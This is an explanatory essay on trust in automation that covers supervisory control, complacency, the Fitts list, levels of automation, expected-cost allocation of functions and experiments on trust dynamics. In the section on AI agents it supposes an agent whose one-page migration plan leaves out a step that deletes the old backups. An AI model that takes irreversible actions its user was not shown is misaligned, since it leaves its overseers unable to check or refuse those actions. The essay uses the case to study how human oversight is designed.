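# Trust in automation as a safety issue: overtrust, complacency and the division of tasks between people and machines

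## What supervising an automated system involves

Trust in automation concerns people who leave a task to an automated system but still answer for the result, such as pilots with an autopilot engaged, control-room operators in a chemical plant and drivers of partly automated cars. They sometimes stop checking the system, accept its mistakes, or find that they cannot take over when it fails. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call their work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes when needed, instead of controlling the process directly. Sheridan and Hennessy's report of a National Research Council workshop, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, similarly defines it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control.

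### An operator and a tank

A plant might have a storage tank that receives liquid from one process and supplies another, and its level has to stay near 60%. An operator controlling the level by hand reads a gauge every few minutes and turns the outlet valve. If the plant installs an automatic controller, a sensor measures the level, and the controller moves the valve many times a minute to correct any difference from 60%. The operator no longer touches the valve, but she still has to supervise the controller. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan divided that job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning in his short essay *Automation*.

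Before the controller runs, the operator plans what level suits the day's production and at what point she would step in. She then instructs the machine (Sheridan's "programming") by entering the target level and the alarm limits. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch because the machine follows a wrong instruction just as it would a right one. *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA review of cockpit automation (Wiener and Curry, 1980), describes an airline crew who entered their starting position into the navigation computer as a northern latitude when they were in the southern hemisphere. Neither the crew nor the computer detected the error until after takeoff, and the aircraft had to turn back because nobody could reset the system in flight.

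A person supervising an automated system has to check its readings against other information. If a tank's level sensor sticks at 60% and that is the level the controller is set to hold, the controller leaves the valve alone and the display keeps showing 60% while the tank slowly fills. Looking at the display more often will not reveal the fault, but comparing it with the flow rates will. If 12 cubic metres an hour come in and 10 go out, the tank gains 6 cubic metres in three hours, so a level reading that has not changed must be wrong. Wiener and Curry gave the similar example of a pilot's fuel check. An aircraft 100 miles from its destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons an hour, needs 50 gallons to get there, so 40 gallons is not enough. They observed that laboratory research on vigilance had mostly tested whether people detect simple signals such as a light, while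 real monitoring takes arithmetic and memory. Monitoring also tends to come second to whatever events force on the operator, so it is likely to lapse during a busy shift.

When something looks wrong, the operator has to work out what it is before she intervenes. A stuck sensor, a jammed valve and a leak need different responses, and a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than the original fault. Wiener and Curry described an accident involving a twin-engine Nord 262. To stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine, designers had added a device that automatically feathered the propeller of a dead engine (turned its blades edge-on to the air). Just after the plane left Los Angeles, the device feathered the right propeller because a hydraulic hose in its sensing mechanism had broken, although the right engine had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, the one still driving the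 aircraft. The plane came down in the Pacific, and people died.

The operator's last role is to learn from experience. After a sensor fault, she may check that sensor more often or ask for a second one. She also learns from two years of correct readings that checking turns up nothing. That conclusion is fair given the evidence she has, which is part of why overreliance is hard to prevent.

Systems differ in how many of these roles the machine takes over and how much authority it has in them. Sheridan wrote that even with the roles listed, it remains difficult to understand what part people should play in each setting.

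### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on the subject, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or leaving the task to it, whatever the person thinks of it. Trust and reliance often don't match. The tank operator may trust the controller but still work by hand because switching it on takes longer than the job, or distrust it but leave it running because she has four other tanks to watch. Lee and See therefore kept attitude and behaviour separate. Workload, self-confidence and shortage of time also affect what people do, and a researcher who infers trust from reliance alone will mistake those influences for trust.

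Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. High trust is well calibrated when the system's capabilities justify it. Overtrust is trust greater than those capabilities justify. An operator overtrusts the controller if she believes it can detect a stuck sensor when it cannot, even if she is right to trust it with everything else.

Complacency, in the sense most useful for research, means checking an automated system less often than some standard requires, and so missing failures or noticing them late. Automation bias means relying on the machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can lead to an omission error, where the operator fails to act because no alarm sounded, or a commission error, where the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by draining a tank that is already low.

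In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that an operator chooses to turn the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, which they said is commonly caused by false alarms. Abuse is when designers automate functions, or managers introduce automation, without due regard for how it affects human performance. An example would be a plant that automates sixty tanks and leaves one operator to watch them all because watching was the only job left. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An investigator who finds that an operator failed to check should therefore also ask who designed the job.

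### Why overreliance is a hazard

Careless manual control of the valve produces a bad level within minutes, and everyone can see it. But when an operator stops checking a working controller, the level stays correct, so the lapse goes unnoticed until the controller fails. By then the plant may have been running for months without a check that its safe operation depended on.

A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to operate, often treats the human supervisor as a separate barrier behind the machine, so that an accident requires the machine to fail and the person to miss the failure. If the machine fails once in 10,000 hours and the person catches 99% of failures, an uncaught failure occurs once in 1,000,000 hours. If the person catches only half, an uncaught failure occurs once in 20,000 hours, which is fifty times as often, even though the machine is just as reliable.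 In general, if the machine fails at a rate *f* and the person catches a fraction *c* of failures, uncaught failures occur at the rate *f*(1 − *c*).

However, *c* may depend on *f*. Suppose engineers improve the machine tenfold, to one failure in 100,000 hours. If its better record leads the operator to check less, and she now catches half the failures instead of 99%, an uncaught failure occurs once in 200,000 hours, five times as often as with the worse machine and the attentive operator. The improvement reduces uncaught failures only if she still catches more than 90%. These figures are illustrative, and whether people actually check less is a question for experiments. Wiener and Curry thought it plausible that intermediate reliability would be the most insidious, because it is good enough to give an impression of high reliability, while the operator may be unable to handle the failure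 when it comes. They also found it odd that authors at the time routinely presented the human as the "standby controller" in case of breakdown, and almost as routinely added that humans are poor monitors, likely to miss critical signals.

Another weakness of treating the person as a separate barrier is that she usually depends on the machine for her information. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) describe an example from air traffic control in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*. In May 1976 the radar data processing at Miami Center failed for five minutes. The indicator meant to warn of a frozen display also failed, and the controllers' screens went on showing an apparently normal picture. Closer attention to those screens would not have revealed the fault. Multiplying the machine's failure rate by the person's assumes that the two fail independently,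 but here a single fault disabled the machine and hid its failure from the controllers.

### What automation gains, and what disuse costs

A half-attentive supervisor should be compared with the same person doing the task by hand. If the tank operator let the level go dangerously wrong once in 1,000 hours when working the valve herself, one uncaught failure in 20,000 hours would still be twenty times better. Automation usually does improve routine performance. Wiener and Curry assumed that an automatic system almost always performs a control task satisfactorily, and some systems do what people can't, such as an airliner's yaw damper, which makes corrections too fast for a pilot to make by hand. Their best safety example was the ground proximity warning system, which alerts a crew when the aircraft is dangerously close to terrain. After Congress required it in 1974, crashes into terrain fell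 sharply in the United States and worldwide.

Pilots often denounced that same device for its false alarms. Billings and colleagues printed one captain's account in full. On approach to San Francisco, the captain had deliberately steepened the descent, and the system responded with a "pull up" command so loud that it blocked the crew's callouts and the radio. The captain landed anyway. The captain considered the system of immense benefit, but wrote that a few malfunctions are enough to create real doubt in a pilot's mind, and that because the alarm has several possible triggers, the pilot has to guess which one set it off. Such doubt is dangerous because the next alarm might be a genuine warning of a hillside.

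Disuse also wastes the benefits of automation where nobody is in immediate danger. Lee and See cited paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers, which limited what the mills could gain from them. Telling people to trust machines less is therefore a poor general remedy, because it would help an operator who overtrusts but harm one who already ignores a useful alarm.

### How "complacency" became a term

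The worry developed in American aviation in the 1970s. In November 1973, a group of pilots, flight surgeons, psychologists and engineers began meeting under NASA's auspices, dissatisfied with accident reports that gave "pilot error" as the cause without explaining why the pilot erred. Barnhart, Billings and colleagues (1975) set out the group's scheme for coding incidents in *A Method for the Study of Human Factors in Aircraft Operations*. A factor was "enabling" if the incident probably would not have happened without it, and "associated" if it was present and pertinent but probably not essential. They warned that sorting factors was a matter of judgement, and that such data could show which factors accompanied which errors but could not prove cause.

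NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others, began work in April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first three months, and Billings and colleagues already listed the human problems of increasing automation among the subjects they planned to study. According to MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021), a review of later research, ASRS defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified ...". Accident investigators also used the word. A paper titled "Complacency - It Kills" appears in the International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977*.

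At first, analysts seldom coded complacency as a factor in incidents. When NASA analysts examined 32 reported altitude deviations in 1978, they listed complacency once among the associated factors and distraction 13 times. Yet one pilot in those reports described something very close to complacency. The crew had found their aircraft 1,000 feet low and still sinking with the autopilot engaged, and the pilot remarked that after hours of perfect performance one tends to leave altitude out of the instrument scan.

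By 1980 people were using the word "complacency" about automation. Wiener and Curry quoted a flight training manager who blamed automation for "a tendency to breed inactivity or complacency". The manager reported that good first officers had shown it when they moved back to the older Boeing 707 to train for command, after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011, and that the airline had doubled their enroute training time. This was one manager's impression, with no comparison group, and rusty flying skills might explain some of what the manager saw.

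Wiener himself soon had doubts about the word. In 1981 he gave a corporate aviation safety seminar a paper called "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a page by an aviation safety consultancy, cites the paper as defining complacency, paradoxically, as "caused by the very things that should prevent accidents", such as experience and training. If that is right, the usual advice to train people more could make matters worse. NASA ASRS has continued to name complacency as a significant factor in incidents across aviation professions. According to SKYbrary's *Complacency*, critics object that the term has no precise definition and gives only an illusion of understanding what causes risk.

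The critics have a point about how investigators apply the concept of complacency. The ASRS wording combines a feeling, a lapse in watching and a verdict that the person's assumption was unjustified, and that verdict is easy to reach once something has gone wrong. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light, did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and flew into the ground. They failed to monitor the flight, but the crash alone does not show whether they were complacent or merely distracted. Likewise, a missed sensor fault does not show that the tank operator was complacent until someone has stated how often she should have checked, given how often such sensors fail, how serious an overflow would be and what else she had to do.

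## How tasks are divided between people and machines

How often the tank operator should check her controller depends on her other tasks, most of which the plant's designers set before she started work. The designers decided which tasks a person does, which a machine does and which they share, a decision that human factors researchers call allocation of function. Researchers have proposed methods for making this decision since 1951, but some of their colleagues think the methods are based on a mistaken view of how automation affects work.

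### The Fitts list

The oldest method is a list. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report by ten authors on research for air navigation and traffic control, and one chapter compared people with machines in 11 statements. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprinted the statements in the course of defending them. In shortened form they are:

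| People appeared better at | Machines of the day appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part when it matters | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
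| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Later writers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer who followed it literally would automate everything in the right-hand column and give the rest to a person. In the tank example, the controller would operate the valve, leaving the operator to deal with the reading that makes no sense.

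In their list comparing people with machines, Fitts and his co-authors wrote only that people "appear to surpass" present-day machines in some respects, and added that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. They recognised that cost, technical feasibility, training and the upkeep of skills might also matter when dividing tasks. They urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when one breaks down, and they wanted people to have active roles because activity keeps them alert. Using the list to justify a job that consists of watching therefore goes against the report it came from. In 1962, Fitts wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list", and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

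The caution about future machines was justified. De Winter and Dodou conceded in 2011 that computers could already sometimes surpass people at recognising faces, reading lips and answering basic knowledge questions. Machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning, and statistical prediction was competing with human judgement. They still thought the list broadly right, because in highly automated systems people kept track of the bigger picture, reasoned inductively and improvised.

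That defence is much weaker in 2026. AI models now recognise patterns in images and sound, infer rules from examples and draw on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Working as agents, they carry out long jobs such as writing and testing software, and they change their approach when a step fails, which is improvisation in the ordinary sense. The claim that people are better at detecting faint signals was doubtful even earlier, since electronic detectors can register single photons. So the statements about detection, patterns, improvisation, memory and induction no longer hold as general claims about what people do better. Judgement is harder to compare, because it involves both predicting what will happen, which machines can do competitively, and deciding which risks are worth taking and on whose behalf, which is not really a question of ability.

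The column of machine strengths is also out of date, though less obviously. It still fits conventional software, but a large language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a plant that needs one step done identically ten thousand times is better off with an ordinary program. Information is also hard to erase from a language model. A user can clear a conversation, but engineers have no simple way to remove a single fact from a trained network.

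General AI capabilities are also a poor guide to what the machine in a particular plant can do. If nobody has connected the flow meters to the tank controller, the controller cannot compare the level with the flow, however capable its software, but the operator can walk over and read the meters.

### Levels and stages of automation

A choice between person and machine is too coarse for most systems. Fitts and his co-authors had already distinguished four arrangements for air traffic control, running from fully automatic control to control by people with better displays. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulators, drew a finer scale of ten levels:

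1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
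7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if its program determines that the person should know.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all and, if it does it, whether to tell the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for overreliance because it reverses the effect of inattention. A distracted person at level 5 blocks a good action by failing to approve it, whereas a distracted person at level 6 allows a bad one by failing to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without asking, and the levels differ mainly in how much the person finds out afterwards. The scale therefore combines the machine's authority with the person's information, which a designer can set separately.

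*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a job into four stages rather than treating it as a single decision: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. Later researchers use "degree of automation" to cover both how many stages the machine handles and how much authority it has at each.

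A hospital patient may receive an opioid painkiller through an infusion pump after surgery. Too much of the drug can slow breathing until the patient dies. If the hospital automates the acquisition of information, sensors measure breathing and blood oxygen continuously, instead of a nurse counting breaths every hour or so. If it also automates the analysis, software combines the readings, detects that breathing has been slowing for twenty minutes and sounds an alert. If it automates the choice of action as well, the system recommends halving the dose or stopping the pump. If it automates the last stage, carrying out the action, the system stops the pump itself.

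Each stage can go wrong in a different way. A sensor that has slipped off a finger gives a false reading, and the nurse may treat it. If the software misreads dangerous breathing as sleep, no alert sounds, and a nurse who waits for alerts makes an omission error. If the software recommends restarting the drug based on a false reading and the nurse agrees, she makes a commission error. If it stops the pump without telling her, the patient may lie in pain for an hour before anyone knows why.

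The hospital can also automate different functions to different levels. It might automate sensing and analysis fully and then choose between level 5, where the pump stops only if the nurse approves, and level 6, where it stops after thirty seconds unless she cancels. If she is often two rooms away, level 6 looks safer, because the patient only loses some pain relief if she misses a message, but might die if the pump keeps running at level 5. For a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, level 5 would look safer, because stopping that drug can kill. The ten levels help a designer see this choice, but the designer also has to know what each error does to the patient.

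Some practitioners have tried the levels of automation and given them up. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes a 2013 report on flight-deck automation about airlines that had written a rigid hierarchy of levels into their policies. Several dropped it after some experience. A crew can engage the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) independently, and the combinations can't be ranked in a single order. The paper's other example is a petroleum engineers' workshop in September 2014, where a speaker whose group had been reviewing the levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody said yes. The car industry, by contrast, has adopted a standard set of levels for driving automation.

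These are anecdotes, and the airlines' complaint is about a single ladder, which the four stages were partly meant to replace. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated that answer. They thought that adding more ladders, one for each stage or function, risked describing each individual system without producing general predictions. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied to similar doubts from the engineer David Kaber, arguing that researchers could meet some of the concerns about the model's use in design by simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others. I think the stages are too useful as a vocabulary to drop, since a machine that alerts a person is plainly a different design from one that acts. Experiments can test whether the stages also predict how well people perform.

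### Choosing by expected cost

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a calculation for weighing one kind of error against another, which neither the list nor the levels give a designer. It covers one common task, detecting that something has failed. The designer needs to know how often the person and the machine each miss a real failure, how often each raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and how much benefit or harm results from correct and incorrect decisions.

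If correct decisions cost nothing, the sum is short. Let *p* be the chance that a case contains a real event, *m* the chance of missing an event that is there, and *a* the chance of a false alarm when there is none. Then

expected cost per case = *p* × *m* × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *p*) × *a* × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose that on the hospital ward a miss does 1,000 units of harm and a false alarm does 10. The nurse misses 10% of events and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other cases. The machine misses 2% of events but raises a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. If 1 case in 100 is a real event, the nurse's misses do an average of 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 1.00 unit of harm per case and her false alarms do 0.99 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.099, for a total of about 1.10. The machine's misses do 0.20 and its false alarms 0.495, for a total of about 0.70, so the ward should prefer the machine.

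If only 1 case in 1,000 is a real event, the order reverses, and the nurse's errors cost about 0.20 per case and the machine's about 0.52. Both are as good at detection as before, but the machine's better detection has far fewer events to catch, while there are about as many ordinary cases in which it can raise a false alarm. The two cost the same when about 1 case in 200 is an event. If a ward with 1 event in 1,000 cases bought the machine because it wrongly believed its rate was above 1 in 200, its errors would cost more than twice as much as with the nurse.

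Sheridan and Parasuraman noted that the method can also compare different modes of automation, so the choice need not be between one detector and the other. The ward could respond when either the nurse or the machine detects an event, or only when both do. If their errors are independent, the same figures give these costs per case:

| Arrangement | Event in 1 of 100 cases | Event in 1 of 1,000 cases |
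|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Machine alone | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Respond if either detects an event | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Respond only if both do | 1.18 | 0.12 |

At each rate of events, one of the shared arrangements has the lowest cost, but only if the nurse keeps checking patients herself. If events are rare and she confirms every alarm without examining the patient, the ward is effectively relying on the machine alone, and the cost rises from 0.12 to 0.52. If events are common and she stops looking whenever the machine is silent, the "either" arrangement also amounts to relying on the machine alone, and the cost rises from 0.61 to 0.70.

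Designers seldom have the numbers this calculation needs. Jamieson and Skraaning quoted a 1985 paper by Price, who judged that allocation methods needed large quantities of data on human performance, matched to the conditions of each new design. Price wrote that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will". More than thirty years later, Jamieson and Skraaning thought that the prediction had held up. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, likewise saw little progress in balancing functions between people and computers more than 60 years after researchers had recognised the problem. For a rare event, even *p* may be a guess, but the calculation is still useful because a designer can find the break-even point and consider which side of it the real system is likely to be on.

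### Whether automation replaces work or changes it

In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan made an early objection to comparing people with machines at all. Jordan accepted that the facts in the various versions of the Fitts list were correct, but argued that anyone who describes a person's work in terms that also fit a machine has made the person replaceable, because engineers can then build a machine to that description. Jordan wrote that people are flexible but inconsistent, whereas machines are consistent but inflexible, and that designers should treat the two as complementary.

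De Winter and Dodou called this paradox fallacious, because the list credits people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically. In 1951 Fitts and his co-authors could write that no one had built a machine that reasons inductively. De Winter and Dodou's reply was reasonable while that was true, but such machines now exist. A designer who applied the list literally to the AI of 2026 would give it nearly every task, the result Jordan said the comparison would lead to. Jordan's own contrast is also out of date, because AI agents are flexible and not perfectly consistent. If people and machines still complement each other, a better reason is that they make different mistakes. This difference made the shared arrangements on the ward cheaper, and it can exist even when the machine is the better detector.

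Many designers automate whatever is technically possible or pays for itself without making the comparison, and leave the rest to the operator, a practice known as leftover allocation. Parasuraman and colleagues accepted technical capability and low cost as valid reasons to automate, provided that human performance in the whole system does not suffer. They warned that improving each subsystem separately does not usually produce the best overall system. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) called leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions the "classic" approach, and argued that automating industrial processes may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. On the ward, the remaining work might be replacing slipped sensors, silencing false alarms and, a few times a year, rescuing a patient who has stopped breathing.

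Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, rejected the question of who does what and wanted designers to ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together". Lists like Fitts's are based on the assumption that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest as it was. Dekker and Woods argued that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

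On the ward, for example, the nurse used to count the patient's breaths at the bedside, where she also noticed if the patient was pale, confused or slurring words. When a machine takes over the counting, she may stop making these other observations, which no designer listed as a function. She also has new tasks, such as setting alarm limits and judging whether an alert is real, and she can make new mistakes in doing them. Her 10% miss rate was for counting at the bedside and may not hold when she is watching a screen at the end of the corridor.

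*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to Fitts's whole programme. It argues that human engineering aimed from the beginning to make people perform more reliably, like the machines it compared them to, mainly through training, design and automation. That is hard to reconcile with the foreword to the 1951 report, which, as de Winter and Dodou pointed out, warned human engineers against relying exclusively on a machine model of human behaviour.

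De Winter and Dodou replied to the critics mainly by arguing that the Fitts list is a scientific theory that explains the allocations designers have already made, not a procedure for making new ones. They argued that it does well as a theory because it is simple, applies to many kinds of system, and agrees with what designers automate, which is mostly routine work. They reduced it to a rule: "if the machine surpasses the human, the function must be automated". They objected that theories of complementarity do not tell a designer whether to automate a given function and are hard to prove wrong.

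The last point is fair, because an engineer has to decide whether the pump will stop by itself, and advice to make the machine a good team player does not settle that. But agreement with existing practice is poor evidence that the practice is safe. Leftover allocation would produce much the same pattern, with machines doing the routine work and people the rest, whether or not the people could still do their part. De Winter and Dodou also use "must" in their rule, which turns a description of what designers do into an instruction based on performance alone.

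Dekker, Woods and Erik Hollnagel had dismissed situation awareness (knowing the current state of a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next), mental workload and trust as folk concepts that no evidence could refute. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports these concepts, and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, separately from how well people perform. They also said that the critics had misdescribed their model of stages and levels. They had a good case on this point, because they had written in 2000 that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is very nearly Dekker and Woods's own thesis.

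The two camps agree that automation changes the work, but disagree about whether anyone can predict the change from a scheme of stages and levels. Researchers can measure workload and trust, but this does not settle the disagreement, because a measurable quantity can still be hard to forecast for a system that nobody has built. The inputs to the expected-cost method should therefore come from trials of the nurse working with the machine, since error rates measured for each alone may be wrong as soon as the hospital installs the system.

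### Dividing work with AI agents

Recent proposals for AI agents have mostly returned to levels of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver is close to Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, and an observer is somewhere above level 6. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer may require even a very capable agent to ask before acting. This departs from a literal use of the Fitts list, but Sheridan and Verplank's scale already allowed it.

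In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) consider what workers want, which the older schemes left out. They asked 1,500 American workers across 104 occupations how much they wanted agents to take over in their own tasks, using a five-point scale of human involvement. De Winter and Dodou had listed job satisfaction and motivation among the many things that the Fitts list does not model. Workers' wishes don't measure safety, though, because someone may be happy to hand over the task that keeps her able to notice a failure.

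Agents also fit poorly into most of the older schemes, which assume that a designer divides the work before it starts. Research on adaptive allocation, in which tasks move between person and machine during operation, is the main exception. An agent splits a job into steps as it goes, may pass some of them to other agents, and may choose which ones to bring to the user. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to move its patient records to a new database, which takes 400 steps. The user could approve every step, but would probably stop reading long before the end. Or the user could approve a one-page plan that leaves out the step in which the agent deletes the old backups. In both cases the user is an "approver" and the system is at level 5, but the checks are very different. The description of a level should therefore state what the person is approving and whether she can see enough to refuse.

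While working on highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with a single one that represented the rest, and whether one crew member should talk to the agents or the whole crew should hear them. They found no useful guidance in research on levels of automation. An office whose staff share a dozen AI agents faces the same two decisions, and a scale of automation levels built around one user and one agent does not help with either.

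## How trust forms and when it leads to reliance

Designers who divide work between people and machines often let the person choose when to use the automation. The tank operator can let the controller run or operate the valve herself, and her opinion of the controller affects her choice. Researchers began studying such opinions in the 1980s, using ideas about trust between people.

### Muir's theory and the pasteurisation plant

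*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes how Bonnie Muir built the first detailed theory of trust in machines from two accounts of human trust. Muir took her view of what trust consists of from Bernard Barber, who treated it as a set of expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will do their jobs competently, and that they will meet their responsibility to put someone else's interests first when their role requires it. For a pump, competence means delivering the flow the operator asked for, and responsibility means doing the job its designers gave it.

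Muir drew on research on close relationships by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, which described trust as growing in stages. At first, a person trusts a partner who is predictable, having acted consistently so far. Later she judges the partner to be dependable in general, and finally she has faith that the partner will be dependable even in situations she has never seen. Muir expected operators to go through the same stages with a new machine.

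Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested the theory on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Milk flowed from a vat through a heater, and a valve sent it on if it was hot enough, back to the vat if too cool, or to waste if burned. Six male engineering students ran the plant, setting the pump by hand or leaving it to an automatic controller. The pump delivered exactly the flow requested in some versions of the plant and had a constant or randomly varying error in others. Its display could be wrong in the same two ways.

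Trust was highest in the exact pump and lowest in the variable one. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even signs that did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function but not to independent equipment. Lee and See noted that in this and later research, a small unpredictable fault harmed trust more than a large constant one. That makes sense, because an operator can work around a constant error. If the pump always runs 10% fast, she can set it to 20 litres a second to get 22.

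The stages, however, appeared in reverse order. Faith best predicted the students' overall trust early on, then dependability, and finally predictability. Lee and See argued that the three are not stages. New operators have seen little of the machine's behaviour, but they may have read a description of what it is for, so their trust starts from that description.

Even the reversed order is in doubt. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and tested twelve male students. Three were excluded after their plants crashed, and dependability was the best predictor at every point tested. In a further experiment with twelve engineering students, six of them women, dependability was the best predictor at three points and faith at the fourth. But people who rate a pump as dependable tend to rate it as predictable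 too, and with six or nine participants, small differences can determine which rating predicts best. None of these experiments is strong evidence for any fixed order.

### How trust falls and recovers

John Lee and Neville Moray studied how trust changes from one trial to the next. Their 1992 experiment used a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater that could each be run automatically or by hand. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each. A pump stopped responding accurately on trial 26, and a second fault began on trial 40. Trust rose gently while the pump worked, dropped sharply at each fault and then took several trials to recover.

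Lee and Moray first tried to predict trust from the current trial alone, but that left out its history. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the equation that replaced it:

*T*(*t*) = φ₁*T*(*t* − 1) + *A*₁*P*(*t*) + *A*₁φ₂*P*(*t* − 1) + *A*₂*F*(*t*) + *A*₂φ₃*F*(*t* − 1) + *a*(*t*)

- *T*(*t*) is trust on trial *t*, and φ₁ is the fraction of the previous trial's trust that carries over.
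- *P*(*t*) is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input. *A*₁ is the weight it receives, and φ₂ adjusts that weight for the previous trial's performance.
- *F*(*t*) records whether a fault occurred. *A*₂ is its weight, which is negative because faults lower trust, and φ₃ adjusts it for a fault on the previous trial.
- *a*(*t*) is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

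Suppose, using made-up values, that φ₁ is 0.6, steady performance adds 3.2 points on every trial, a fault takes away 2 points and φ₃ is zero. Trust then settles at 8, since 0.6 × 8 + 3.2 = 8. If a fault occurs on one trial, trust falls to 6 and then rises to 6.8, 7.3 and 7.6 over the next three, even though the pump is working perfectly again. If the fault stays, trust falls from 6 to 4.8 to 4.1 and keeps falling towards 3.

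Real operators' trust recovered better than that when faults lasted. According to Lee and See, it fell only until the operators understood the fault and learned to accommodate it. The equation can produce such a recovery only through its performance terms, when operators who have learned to manage the fault restore the plant's output.

Trust did not fully return to its old level in Lee and Moray's experiment. Lee and See suggested that operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see how well the automatic pump worked, and so could not tell that it had improved. By contrast, drivers' trust in a simulated automated car dipped only just after a request to take over, then went on rising with trouble-free driving, according to Jieun Lee's summary of Kraus et al. (2019), *The more you know*.

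A small difference in trust between two operators can grow because operators learn about a controller by using it. The one who trusts it slightly more switches it on, sees it work and comes to trust it further, while the other works by hand and learns nothing about it. Lee and See added that people may check highly trusted automation less often, in which case trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Operators who use the automation but never check it therefore also have poor evidence about it.

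Yang and colleagues found that an automated aid's individual failures lowered trust more than its individual successes raised it. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen. In each trial, they chose a picture, saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid.

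This asymmetry is not necessarily a bias. When an aid is usually right, even a careful observer should adjust their estimate of its reliability more after a failure than after a success. Someone who has seen an aid succeed nine times in ten and estimates its reliability at 90% should raise the estimate to 10 in 11, or 91%, after another success and lower it to 9 in 11, or 82%, after a failure. The failure moves the estimate nine times as far because it was more surprising.

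They also found that participants lost more trust in the aid after it failed if their own final answer was wrong too. This reaction is harder to justify, because participants who ignored the bad advice and answered correctly had the same evidence against the aid. In a workplace, this would mean that people learn less about a machine's weaknesses from near misses than they should.

### Comparing trust with self-confidence

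Whether an operator uses an automatic controller depends on her confidence in her own skill as well as her trust in the controller. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments on the pasteurisation plant, and he and Moray published some of this work in 1994. Operators tended to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in controlling the plant by hand, and manual control otherwise.

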